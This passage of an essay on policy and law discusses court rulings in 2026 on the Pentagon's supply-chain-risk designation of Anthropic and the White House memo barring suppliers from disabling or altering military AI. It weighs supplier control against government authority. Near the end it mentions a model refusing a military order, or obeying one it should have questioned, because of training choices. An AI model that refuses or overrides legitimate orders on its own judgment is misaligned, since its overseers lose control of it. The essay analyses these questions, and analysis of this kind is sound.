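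The courts disagreed. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the government's record "slim". The court found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld", November 2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

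On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's argument about authority is strong because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can remove a company's managers. A supplier that could switch off a targeting system during a war would hold a veto that no law had given it. The civilian clerk Stanton used to keep a cipher from Grant, by contrast, worked for the government.

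Anthropic's argument is about the tool. A manufacturer may know that its product is unsuitable for some uses, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who was later in the majority, calling the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Her colleague Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. The judges offered these concerns as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust the supplier, but they are at least as good a reason not to let the model choose whom to kill.

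The dispute is easier to judge if we separate contract terms from technical power over the software. The government can see a contract term beforehand and reject it. A hidden ability to disable or alter the software is much harder to defend, because a commander might not discover it until he needed the system. The White House's June memorandum does not clearly separate the two. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

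A supplier with no veto and no remote access still helps decide how a model behaves, because it trained the model. If the model refuses an order, or obeys one it should have questioned, the cause may be choices that engineers made long before any officer used it. Under the tracing condition, those engineers may bear some of the responsibility. Armed forces that want to exclude the supplier from decisions would have to test the model thoroughly themselves, and would still need the supplier's help to correct some of the model's faults.
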